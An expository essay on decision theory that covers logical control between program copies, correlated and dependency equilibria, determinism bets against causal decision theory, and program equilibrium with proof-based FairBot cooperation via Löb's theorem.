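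The objection fails, even for a coin toss, when the agents also share a program. Suppose both agents run the same program S without errors. If both see a 1, both run S(1). An observer who knows that s = 1 may still not know what S(1) returns, so each agent's action remains evidence about the other's, as with Altair's calculators. This dependence remains until the observer works out what S(1) returns, whereas learning the observation is enough to remove the dependence between agents who share only that observation.

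In this second role, the observation determines which computation each agent runs, so copies are guaranteed to make the same decisions only while they receive the same observations.

### A copy on a spaceship

A comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a forum post that followed Dai's, illustrates this with a perfect simulation of someone's mind, sent away on a spaceship. If neither the person nor the simulation receives any data from outside, they carry out identical computations. By deciding what to do, the person also settles what the simulation does, however far away it is. The comment calls this "logical control". The post itself recommends choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation.

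The original and the simulation can keep learning without losing this link. If someone sends year-old news to the ship and both read it at the corresponding point in their computations, they remain synchronized. Data can flow in both directions this way. Only what both minds have observed, and what they conclude from it, is available for logical control.

For example, suppose both copies run the same deterministic program S, and each must press button 0 or button 1. Both receive the same bit h. The copy at home also receives a private bit g, and the copy on the ship receives a private bit g′. All three bits are fair and independent. The copy at home presses S(h, g), and the copy on the ship presses S(h, g′).

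If both copies need to press button h, the program "press the shared bit" always succeeds, even though neither copy knew h when the ship left. If the copy on the ship instead needs to press button g, it succeeds half the time, whatever S is. The copy at home knows g, but the ship copy's choice is a function of h and g′, which are independent of g. Nobody on the ship can therefore learn anything about g by watching which button the copy presses, which is why logical control over any distance does not allow messages to be sent faster than light.

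An agent that overlooks this restriction can do worse than one that ignores its private bit. Suppose the pair earns $10 if both copies press the same button, plus $4 for each copy that presses the button matching its own private bit. The copy at home sees g and assumes that the other copy will press the same button it does. Pressing g then appears to be worth $16, made up of $10 for the match, $4 for its own bonus and an expected $2 for the other copy's bonus, while pressing the other button appears to be worth only $12.

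So it presses g. But the copy on the ship reasons the same way from g′ and presses g′. They match only half the time, and the pair earns an average of $5 for matching and $8 in bonuses, or $13. If both had pressed h, they would have earned $10 for matching and an average of $4 in bonuses, or $14. The copy at home was right that they run the same program, but wrong to assume that the other copy shared a conclusion that depended on g.

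Private information can still be worth using. If the bonus is $6, pressing the private bit earns the pair an average of $17, while pressing the shared bit earns $16. The two programs are equally good when the bonus is $5. The restriction in the comment is therefore best understood as a limit on what the agent can control. An agent may act on a private bit as long as it takes into account that the other copy will act on a different one. To do this, it must know which of its conclusions rest on private data. A later section covers how to record that.

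### A shared signal without control

Game theorists have studied shared observations for decades without assuming that the players have any code in common. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which each player either yields or dares. With the payoffs that Aumann uses, the game is:

| | Other player yields | Other player dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

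Without a shared signal, the game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3, independently of the other. Yielding is then worth (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 2 = 14/3, and daring is worth (2/3) × 7, which is also 14/3. With probability 1/9, both players dare and get nothing.

Suppose a device chooses one of three outcomes at random, each with probability 1/3: both players yield, only the first dares, or only the second dares. It privately recommends to each player their own action in the chosen outcome. A player told to dare knows that the other was told to yield, and gets 7 by daring and 6 by yielding. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to dare, so yielding is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring is worth 7/2 = 3.5. Neither player can gain by disobeying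 if the other obeys, so this is what Aumann calls a correlated equilibrium. Each player gets an average of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, which is more than 14/3.

Players' decisions can be dependent even if they observe different things. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes the device that Aumann used in 1974, which draws A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether the draw was A, and the other only whether it was C. If the first dares on A and the second dares on C, the result is the equilibrium just described. Each player dares 1/3 of the time, so if their actions were independent, both would dare 1/9 of the time. They never both dare, because their observations are functions of the same draw, which cannot be both A and C.

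Private observations cannot make decisions dependent. In his 1974 paper, Aumann called an event secret to a player if that player can observe it and it is independent of everything the other players jointly know, like the bit g on the home side of the spaceship example. Forges and Ray report his result that if players act only on secret events and agree on the events' probabilities, they can reach exactly the payoffs of the ordinary Nash equilibria.

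The signal makes the players' actions dependent, but neither player controls the other. To calculate what a player would get by disobeying her signal, Aumann holds her information fixed. If she receives "yield" and dares instead, she still believes the other player will dare with probability 1/2. Aumann also considers how a player's own choice could help her guess what others will do, and answers that she is really conditioning on the information that led her to the choice, not on the choice itself. In the terms used earlier, her signal screens off her act from the other player's act.

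The same holds in the public-bit example. If the first agent decides to always play the number on the screen, the probability of a match rises from 0.82 to 0.9. If it decides to always play the other number, the probability falls to 0.1. The first agent's decision changes how likely the two actions are to match, but the second agent still plays the number on the screen 90% of the time.

This lack of control prevents a shared signal from solving the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Aumann's version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. If the players let a coin that both could see decide which of them defects, each would average 3. But the player assigned to cooperate would expect the other to defect, and could get 1 instead of 0 by defecting too. The arrangement therefore fails, even though following the coin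 would correlate the players' moves perfectly.

### What if a deviation is evidence?

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) accepts that correlated equilibrium allows for dependence, but objects that it still judges each deviation as if the player were acting independently. He proposes that each player should instead use the probability of the other's action conditional on her own, which is close to the evidential reading. In a dependency equilibrium, every action that either player might take has the highest conditional expected payoff available to that player.

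In Chicken, this makes it possible for both players to yield and get 6 each. Suppose a player is almost certain that both will yield, but believes that if she dares, the other player yields with probability 2/3, as in the mixed equilibrium. Daring is then worth 14/3 and yielding is worth nearly 6, so she yields. In a correlated equilibrium she would treat the other player's yielding as settled and dare to get 7. In Spohn's comparison, the highest payoff that both players can get is 14/3 when they randomize independently, 5¼ with the best correlated equilibrium and 6 with a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also a dependency equilibrium, but so is mutual defection.

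The result depends entirely on a player's belief about what the other player does if she dares. A shared signal cannot justify that belief, because once a player knows her signal, her own act tells her nothing more about the other player. Spohn anticipates the objection that his players' actions seem to cause each other, and replies that their decision situations (the beliefs and desires they act from) may have a common cause. *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria* drops the assumption that the players' decisions are causally independent but keeps it for their actions.

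This reply locates the dependence in the process of deciding rather than in the observation, as in cases of shared code. Spohn adds that the players are free to break the link between their decisions, and that they defect if they do. A causal decision theorist will ask why a player who can break the link would not do so, and the paper only sketches an answer.

### When does choosing a policy give control?

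Suppose that the two players in Chicken are copies running the same program S, and that they still receive recommendations from the device. There are four possible policies, and both copies follow the same one. The average payoff to each copy is:

- 6 if they yield on either recommendation
- 5 if they obey the device
- 3 if they do the opposite of what it recommends
- 0 if they dare on either recommendation

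An agent that chooses a policy before it receives a recommendation will always yield, but one that waits for the recommendation may not. If it receives "dare", it knows that its twin has received "yield". The twin's action is S(yield) and its own is S(dare), which are different computations. If it expects the twin to obey, daring gives it 7 and yielding gives it 6, so it dares. Both copies reason this way and average 5.

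Under the policy of always yielding, a copy loses 1 when it receives "dare" but gains 4 when its twin does. These cases are equally likely, so the policy is better by 1 on average. An agent that has already received "dare" considers only the loss, because it knows it is not in the other case.

Aumann's players also consider signals they did not receive, but for a different reason. The other players do not know which signal a player received, and their actions depend on what they expect her to do. To predict their actions, she therefore has to ask what she would have done on another signal. She then chooses the best act given the signal she received. An updateless agent also uses the unreceived signals to evaluate its own choice.

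Sometimes an agent only needs to ignore the signal when evaluating an act. *Updateless Decision Theory* distinguishes three rules, which differ in what the agent conditions on when calculating the expected value of its utility U. An evidential agent that has observed o maximizes E(U | a, o), where a is an act. Dai's first updateless rule drops the observation and maximizes E(U | a), where a now means "return this act on input o". His second rule maximizes E(U | π), where π is a whole policy. In Chicken with copies, the first updateless rule is enough if the agent already expects S to yield on "yield".

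The first rule fails when the agent has no such expectation. Suppose Omega copies an agent, gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each gets $10 if the copies choose differently, and nothing otherwise. The copy with number 1 can suppose that S returns A on input 1, but this does not determine what S returns on input 2. If it thinks either answer is equally likely, A and B are both worth $5 and it has no reason to prefer one. Choosing a policy fixes both answers. The policies "A on 1 and B on 2" and "B on 1 and A on 2" are each worth $10, and the copies break the tie the same way because they run the same program. Even if both copies slightly preferred one of these policies, an agent evaluating one act at a time would still need to know what its counterpart does.

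The rule that private information cannot be used for control still holds here, because neither copy uses its private number to choose the policy. Both choose it based on what they have in common, and each then looks up the act that the policy assigns to its own number. Choosing a policy therefore gives an agent control over another agent's action when that action is computed from the same policy, even if the other agent has observed something different. If the two share only an observation, as in the public-bit example, choosing a policy gives no more control over the other agent than choosing an act.

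The comment about the spaceship connects its restriction on private information with counterfactual mugging, since an agent that updates on heads also gives up something in the branch where the coin landed tails. But on the ship, the other copy never receives g, so nothing on that copy's side depends on what S returns for (h, g), unless g′ happens to equal g. In the mugging, Omega works out what S returns on heads even when the coin has landed tails. The link between the branches therefore survives the agent's observation, and an agent that refuses to pay still determines what Omega does in the tails branch. Updating removes the agent's reason to care about that branch, because the agent now gives it a probability of zero.

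Choosing whole policies quickly becomes impractical. An agent that chooses between two acts after seeing n bits has 2^(2^n) possible policies, which is 4 for one bit, 16 for two and 65,536 for four. In the same discussion, the commenter compared never updating to using a giant lookup table. The commenter suggested that a usable theory would involve updating where that was safe, while still making it possible to extract decisions unaffected by private knowledge.

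## How does an action constrain the states that came before it?

The 2009 commenter also claims that the states preceding an action depend on that action. The commenter meant that an agent's choice constrains, in general, which instances of the agent are possible. The action still has no effect on anything that happened before it.

Suppose an agent wakes with its eyes shut in one of two rooms, A and B, both between a west hall and an east hall. It opens its eyes, sees which room it is in, and leaves by the door on its left or the door on its right. In room A it faces north, so the left door leads west. In room B it faces south, so the left door leads east. On entering a hall, it forgets which room it came from.

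Now suppose the agent is in the west hall. If it got there by going left, it was in room A before, and if it got there by going right, it was in room B. Given where the agent is now, we can deduce where it was before from its action, even though going left did not put it in room A.

### Building the state network

The commenter's "state network" divides time into steps and describes the agent at each step by its state. Forward in time, the network includes both states that a binary observation could produce, so "eyes shut" leads to "in A" and "in B". Backward in time, it includes both states that could have led to the present one through a binary action, so "west hall" leads back to "in A" through the left door and to "in B" through the right door.

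These steps can also alternate between backward and forward. From "in A", a step back leads to "eyes shut", and a step forward along the other observation leads to "in B". "In B" is a counterfactual state in the usual sense, the state the agent would have been in if it had seen something else. The construction allows any number of such steps.

Two states belong to the same network if some chain of steps joins them. Since every step can be retraced, the networks are equivalence classes, so each possible state belongs to exactly one. An agent in one network could not have been in another, in the generalized sense that no series of steps, forward or backward, through other observations and actions leads there.

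The commenter adds that the agent's algorithm determines which states belong to which network. For this to be true, a link must count only if the algorithm really takes the action in question. The four policies in the example then give these networks:

| Policy | Networks |
|---|---|
| Always go west (left in A, right in B) | {eyes shut, A, B, west hall} and {east hall} |
| Always go east (right in A, left in B) | {eyes shut, A, B, east hall} and {west hall} |
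| Always go left | {eyes shut, A, B, west hall, east hall} |
| Always go right | {eyes shut, A, B, west hall, east hall} |

If the agent always goes west, the east hall is cut off from every other state. The commenter concludes that choosing an algorithm is equivalent to choosing the networks that cover the set of states. In this example, this is true only if a network includes its links as well as its members, because "always go left" and "always go right" group the states in the same way but connect room A to different halls.

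### Are actions and observations mirror images?

The construction treats action and observation as duals, meaning each becomes the other when time runs backward. The commenter claims this holds in a deterministic, reversible world, where the present state fixes both the past and the future.

One objection in the thread was that reversing time seems to leave actions and observations as they are, because an action changes the environment's state and an observation changes the agent's state whichever way time runs. In the thread's answer, the agent and the environment are players in a game. A point where the agent moves when the game is read from left to right becomes a point where the environment moves when it is read from right to left.

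An observation carries one bit of information from the environment into the agent, so the agent has one possible state before the observation and two after it. In the example, going through a door carries a bit out of the agent, so the agent has two possible states before the action and one after it. The agent no longer knows which room it left, but the open door behind it still shows which room that was. In reverse, the action carries the bit into the agent, as an observation does.

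On this account, the duality depends on forgetting. If the agent remembered which room it came from, "west hall, from A" and "west hall, from B" would be separate states, each with only one predecessor. The actions of an agent that remembers everything can constrain earlier states only if something else in the world responds to what the agent will do.

The commenter described the network as more or less directly rendering the updateless idea that actions depend on states of knowledge, but was not sure what to do with it. It was unclear whether networks that do not contain the agent's current state should matter to its choice. If observations should not influence which strategy an agent chooses, those networks should matter as much as its own. Yet their states are not even counterfactual for the agent, since no zig-zag leads to them.

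### The mugging and the hitchhiker

In counterfactual mugging, the agent starts from the state "asked for $100", which it reaches when the coin lands heads. One step back leads to the state before the flip, and one step forward from there leads to the state where the coin lands tails. The heads and tails states are therefore in the same network, whether the agent pays or refuses.

The network shows that the tails state is accessible, but not why paying on heads would matter there. It would matter because of Omega's prediction. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* includes this prediction by writing the problem as a short program. The program never runs S on "tails", so the only decision is the one on heads, and it affects both branches.

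Parfit's hitchhiker is different, because the choice affects whether the agent reaches the state in which it chooses. Suppose first that the driver never makes a mistake. For an agent that would pay, the network contains "in the desert", "in town" and "home, $1,000 poorer". For an agent that would refuse, it contains only "in the desert" and "left behind". That agent cannot reach "in town", just as an agent that always goes west cannot reach the east hall. So although "in town" comes before the payment, an agent can reach it only if it would pay.

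A causal reasoner who has reached town takes that state as given and keeps the $1,000. But if the driver is infallible, no one who would keep the money ever reaches town. An updateless agent avoids the problem by evaluating its policy as if it were still in the desert. Another approach, covered in a later section, is for the agent to disregard observed facts that depend on its decision.

If the driver is right 99% of the time, the dependence becomes a matter of degree. About 990 of 1,000 agents that would pay reach town, compared with about 10 of 1,000 that would refuse. A network whose links are either present or absent cannot represent this difference, so it would need probabilities.

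### Betting on the past

The hitchhiker's choice constrains an earlier state because a driver predicts it. Philosophers have described a similar constraint that needs no predictor. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at every other time. An act and the laws therefore rule out every past, however remote, that would have led to a different act.

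Determinism creates a difficulty for causal decision theory, as Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*. We are supposed to compare options while holding fixed whatever we cannot causally influence, including what a twin did yesterday and the laws of nature. But if we hold fixed the whole past and deterministic laws, only one option remains possible, so there is nothing to compare.

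The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this difficulty into a bet in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a simplified version in which the agent is certain that determinism is true. She can raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, combined with the actual laws, makes it necessary that she keeps it down. The payoffs are:

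| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise arm** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **Keep arm down** | win $1 | lose $10 |

If she raises her arm, P is false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. The other two combinations cannot occur, so keeping her arm down looks like the obvious choice.

Causal decision theory instead recommends raising her arm. P concerns only yesterday and the laws, neither of which she can influence, so its probability p is the same for both options. Raising her arm is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, so raising it is better by $9 whatever p is. This means choosing a bet that she is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win, which Ahmed considers a refutation of the theory.

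The forum post *Decisions are not about changing the world* removes the puzzle by treating a decision as a way of learning which possible world is actual. In Ahmed's case only two kinds of world are possible, one where she raises her arm and loses $1 and one where she keeps it down and wins $1, so she should hope to learn that she is in the second kind. But this view is close to the evidential reading, and a causal decision theorist will reject it for the same reasons.

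Schwarz does not share Ahmed's intuition about this case. He notes that Ahmed first presents it as a bet on whether the past causes the agent to lower her hand. This hypothesis is partly about what she will do, so its truth may be within her causal control. The objection has less force against a bet on a proposition that is entirely about the past.

### Can the past and the laws both stay fixed?

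*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) uses a proposition of this kind to show that the difficulty goes beyond a single bet. Let D be the claim that certain deterministic regularities are exceptionless laws of nature, and suppose the agent's evidence favors D. Elga describes two cases.

In "Betting on the laws", the agent raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should endorse D.

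In "Newcomb on the past", an agent chooses whether to raise her hand. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises it. She greatly wants H to be true, which is worth M to her, and slightly prefers to keep her hand down, which is worth T. H corresponds to the million dollars in Newcomb's problem, and keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes. Causal decision theorists are therefore under pressure to say that she should keep it down.

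The two verdicts conflict. Suppose she is 90% confident in D whichever act she imagines. If she imagines raising her hand, H must have a probability of at least 0.9, because raising her hand and D together imply H. If she imagines keeping it down, H has a probability of at most 0.1, because D then rules it out. Holding the laws fixed therefore makes the state of the world in 1900 depend on whether she raises her hand. If she holds H fixed instead, she can't remain 90% confident in D under both acts.

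Elga proves this for every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. These theories include evidential decision theory and the main causal theories. On the supposition that she raises her hand, let a be the probability that H and D are both true, and b the probability that H is true and D is false. On the supposition that she keeps it down, H and D cannot both be true; let d be the probability that H is true and D is false, and f the probability that both are false.

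Endorsing D is better than denying it only if a > d + f. Keeping her hand down in the Newcomb case is better only if M(a + b) < Md + T. If this holds for all positive M and T, however large M is compared with T, then a + b ≤ d, so a ≤ d. This contradicts a > d + f, since f cannot be negative.

A causal decision theorist therefore has to give something up, and Elga considers several options. The theorist could say that our choices do influence what the laws are, or that the past would have been different if we had acted differently. She could accept an odd verdict in the Newcomb case because almost nobody has preferences about such facts. She could also abandon the idea that an act's value is its expected value on some supposition. Elga thinks each option is viable but has drawbacks, and he doesn't choose between them.

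In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren suggest two defenses of causal decision theory. One reinterprets the descriptions that pick out what the agent is betting on. The other allows impossible worlds, in which the agent acts differently although neither the past nor the laws have changed. The second defense removes an apparent advantage over functional decision theory. Critics object that functional decision theory requires agents to suppose something impossible, and causal theorists who adopt this defense would do the same to keep the past and the laws fixed.

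James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, gives a different reply to a variant of Ahmed's bet. He argues that if determinism is true, the agent has only one possible act and does not really face a choice, so she should evaluate her options assuming it is false. Kment objects with a bet on determinism itself. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent who followed Joyce's reasoning would bet against determinism to win $1, even if she were almost certain that determinism was true. This seems a strong objection, since she would be ignoring the case she considers most likely.

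### Laws as predictors

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) replies to Elga by treating the laws as an extremely accurate predictor. An agent who starts to raise her hand becomes more confident that the laws and the past predicted she would. So her beliefs when she acts may differ from her beliefs when she first learned about the prizes.

Fusco illustrates this with an agent who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that the agent would go. If the agent is initially 75% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $7.50 in expectation and going is worth $3.75. But as she rides the bus, she becomes more confident that the money is in Secaucus, and once that confidence passes 40%, going is better. She will believe that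 she chose well wherever she ends up.

In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if the prediction was that she would stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus either way. Going is now better by $5, whatever the agent believes about the prediction. So she can begin both problems with the same beliefs, stay in Hoboken in the first and go to Secaucus in the second, and end with different beliefs about the prediction.

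According to Fusco, the same can happen in Elga's two cases. Elga's proof shows that no single probability function supports both choices, but the agent does not have to use the same function when she acts. If she faces both problems at once, adding their payoffs creates a new problem in which neither act has to be better in every case. If keeping her hand down earns $1,000 and a correct bet on the laws earns $2,000, she can reasonably raise her hand. If the bet is worth only $100, she keeps her hand down.

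For Fusco, the dependence between act and past should affect what the agent believes while she deliberates, but the agent should not count a better past as a benefit of her act. On this view, she should still raise her arm in Ahmed's bet, because raising it is better by $9 at every probability of P. Fusco's reply thus answers Elga's proof but leaves in place the case that started the dispute. The reply also assumes that the agent can become more confident in either act at will. Fusco agrees with Joyce that if the agent cannot do this, there is reason to doubt that she faces a real decision.

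### Weighting the evidential and causal assessments

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose a way to handle Ahmed's bet. As Kment describes it, the agent ignores an outcome of an act if she is certain that performing the act and getting that outcome would violate the laws. This eliminates the $10 win and the $10 loss, so she keeps her arm down.

Kment replies with a variant that adds a coin tossed yesterday that had a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising her arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Each act can now lawfully win or lose, so the repair eliminates nothing, and the theory recommends raising her arm because "P or heads" is more likely than "P and tails". But if she raises her arm, P is false and she wins only on heads, a 40% chance. If she keeps it down,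 P is true and she wins on tails, a 60% chance.

Kment's own proposal starts from the facts that the agent's decision does not causally affect, such as the past and the laws. She should hold these facts fixed, and evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with them. Kment shows that the value of an act A is then a weighted average:

U(A) = q × E + (1 − q) × C

E is the evidential value of A, assuming that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A. C is the causal value of A, assuming that they do not. The weight q is the probability that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, given that A is compatible with them.

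This last condition changes the value of q. Suppose she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the unaffected facts determine her act, and that if they do, they are equally likely to determine A or one alternative. Assuming that A is possible rules out the quarter of cases in which they determine the alternative, so q = 0.25/0.75, or 1/3.

In Ahmed's bet, the agent is certain of determinism, so q is 1 and she keeps her arm down. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on q. Kment considers an agent who is 99% confident in the prediction and who, before considering her choice, assigns a probability of 1/2 to the million being in the box. If she is certain that nothing determines her act, the expected value is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both. If she is certain that something does, it is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

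If these values and the weight q are the same for both acts, she should take one box whenever q exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1%. Kment's theory is a compromise between causal and evidential reasoning, but here even a slight suspicion of determinism leads to the evidential answer.

Kment also considers the objection that the theory is discontinuous. Suppose the agent is certain that the past gives one of her acts a chance of 99.99% without making it inevitable. Both acts are still possible, so she should take both boxes. As the chance approaches 100%, the values of one-boxing and two-boxing stay at $500,000 and $501,000. They jump to $990,000 and $11,000 only when she becomes certain that the past determines her act.

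Kment replies that the jump follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that it is possible. As long as both acts have some chance of happening, she learns nothing about the boxes by assuming that either is possible. Once she is certain that the past determines her act, only the act she will perform is possible, so assuming that an act is possible gives her as much information as learning that she performs it. MacAskill found it implausible that small physical changes in a predictor should matter so much. Someone who thinks the same about a chance of one in ten thousand may take the jump as a reason to reject the assumption.

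## How do prediction and proof link agents that share no code?

A predictor can make its output depend on an agent's choice without containing a copy of the agent's code. For example, a mathematician might study a chess program and prove that it will castle on its next move, using methods that have nothing in common with the program's. The prediction matches the move because one computation (the proof) has established the output of another (the program).

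### How accurate does a predictor need to be?

The 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem depends on the sizes of the two prizes. Suppose the opaque box may hold M, the transparent box holds T, and the predictor is right with probability a, whichever choice the agent makes. On the evidential reading, taking only the opaque box is better when aM > (1 − a)M + T, or a > 1/2 + T/(2M). The usual threshold is close to 50% because M ($1,000,000) is a thousand times T ($1,000). Putting $500,000 in the transparent box would raise the threshold to 75%.

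A predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading here. Suppose 99% of people take one box and the predictor always predicts one-boxing. She is right 99% of the time, but the million is there whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. The calculation has to use her accuracy for each choice separately. If she is right about a fraction a₁ of one-boxers and a fraction a₂ of two-boxers, taking one box is better when a₁ + a₂ > 1.001. In this example, a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 0.

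### When is the link logical?

Accuracy alone doesn't show what kind of dependence connects the prediction to the choice. Suppose half the population has slanted handwriting, and 90% of these people take one box, compared with 10% of everyone else. One predictor looks at a handwriting sample and fills the opaque box if the writing slants. Another works through the agent's decision procedure but writes down the wrong answer 10% of the time. Both predictors are right 90% of the time. With either predictor, the evidential calculation for an agent that has never seen its own handwriting gives $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

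The first link disappears once the agent looks at its handwriting, because it then knows whether the million is there and its choice gives it no further evidence. The second link, like the one between Altair's calculators, lasts until the agent has worked out what its procedure returns. On the logical-causal reading, only the second predictor's answer is an effect of the decision.

The dependence is logical only if the prediction comes from a computation whose result would change if the agent's procedure returned something else. A simulation of the agent and a proof about its code both satisfy this condition. A record of how the agent answered the same problem before may also satisfy it, since each earlier answer was an output of the same procedure. Having the agent's code is not enough, because a predictor could have it and still predict by tossing a coin.

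### When each side "knows about" the other

The 2009 comment about the copy on a spaceship makes a broader claim, that an agent can control any mathematical structure if the agent and the structure each contain information about the other. LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory*, an entry on a variant of updateless decision theory, describes the idea more carefully as control over which structure a fixed definition defines. For example, let w be 1 if program S returns "cooperate" on input X, and 0 otherwise. The definition is fixed, but S's output determines whether w is 1 or 0. The definition of pi does not refer to S, so S has no such control over its digits.

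"Knows about" has a different meaning for structures than for agents. A structure "knows about" an agent S if the structure's value depends on what S's procedure returns. A program that always returns 0 doesn't meet this condition, even if it includes S's entire code as a comment. S knows about the structure if it can work out which of its own outputs goes with which value. Suppose a number is 1 when a certain cipher turns S's output into a string that starts with 1. If S can't compute the cipher, its output still determines the number, but S can't tell which outputs would make it 1. Dependence therefore requires only that the structure "know about" the agent, while deliberate control also requires that the agent know about the structure.

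According to the comment, if the structure is itself an agent, the two can trade, each behaving as the other prefers in return for the same. But if each agent's action depends on the other's, it is not obvious that either will ever act. Computer scientists and game theorists have studied this problem using programs that read each other's code.

### Programs that read each other

In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) interviews a researcher who has worked on such programs for years. Oesterheld describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. If both cooperate by giving, each gets $3, and if both defect by taking, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other player gets nothing.

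In the program version, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example goes back to work by Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets $3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most $1.

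Tennenholtz proved that this method lets players reach any payoffs that independent strategies could produce, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to (as stated in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). These payoffs can be unequal. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for average payoffs of $1.80 and $3.40, because the first player would get only $1 by deviating.

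CliqueBot compares text, so an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. They also defect if one copy replaces "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" with "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", although the two instructions mean the same thing. A programmer could add a list of acceptable variants, but would have to think of them all in advance.

An obvious improvement is a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its move. This works against many opponents, but Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* points out that two such programs never finish when they play each other, because each keeps calling the other.

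### How proof closes the circle

FairBot, the main program in Barasz and colleagues' paper, searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, instead of running the opponent. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. This is possible because logicians can express statements about programs as statements about numbers. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

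When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with their code, and so, apparently, would mutual defection. A result from logic called Löb's theorem settles which one occurs. Write □P for "Peano arithmetic proves P". The theorem states:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true") only for statements P that it also proves outright. This may be surprising, since a proof is supposed to guarantee truth. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the axioms proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", they would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false.

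Barasz and colleagues use the theorem to show that two differently written FairBots cooperate, a result they credit to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic can prove each of these steps:

1. □A → B and □B → A. This is what the two programs' code says: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
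2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of step 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from step 4 by Löb's theorem.

Since Peano arithmetic proves both A and B, each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate. The programs don't need to share any code. They can be written in different programming languages, and can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems have enough in common to carry out the argument.

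The proof leads to cooperation rather than defection because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof and defects by default. A program with the moves reversed defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same five steps show that two such programs defect against each other. As Oesterheld tells Filan, the moves are arbitrary labels in the logic. The programs' decisions are equally dependent in both cases, so mutual dependence is not enough to produce cooperation.

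### What can a causal reasoner say?

Critch sees FairBot as a challenge to causal decision theory because no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither output affects the other, so a causal reasoner may conclude that the second program would do better to print "defect", but Critch replies that it cannot do so while the first cooperates.

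This seems right about the programs, but causal decision theory can still recommend that a programmer submit FairBot. The opponent reads the submitted code, so the choice of program causally affects the opponent's move. The dispute remains only over what the program itself should do once it is running. Oesterheld tells Filan that taking the programmer's point of view makes the question less philosophical, but that nobody has fully worked out how that point of view relates to the program's.

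### Provers with limited resources

No one could run FairBot as defined above, because no algorithm can always determine whether a proof exists. Critch therefore has each FairBot search only for proofs of at most k characters. If k is too small, it finds nothing and defects. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens when k is very large, and none of them initially gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof.

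Critch proves that the searches succeed, using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A single general argument, whose length does not depend on k, shows that two FairBots with limit k cooperate for every sufficiently large k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k down. The proof's length therefore grows roughly with the number of digits in k, while the limit grows with k itself, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

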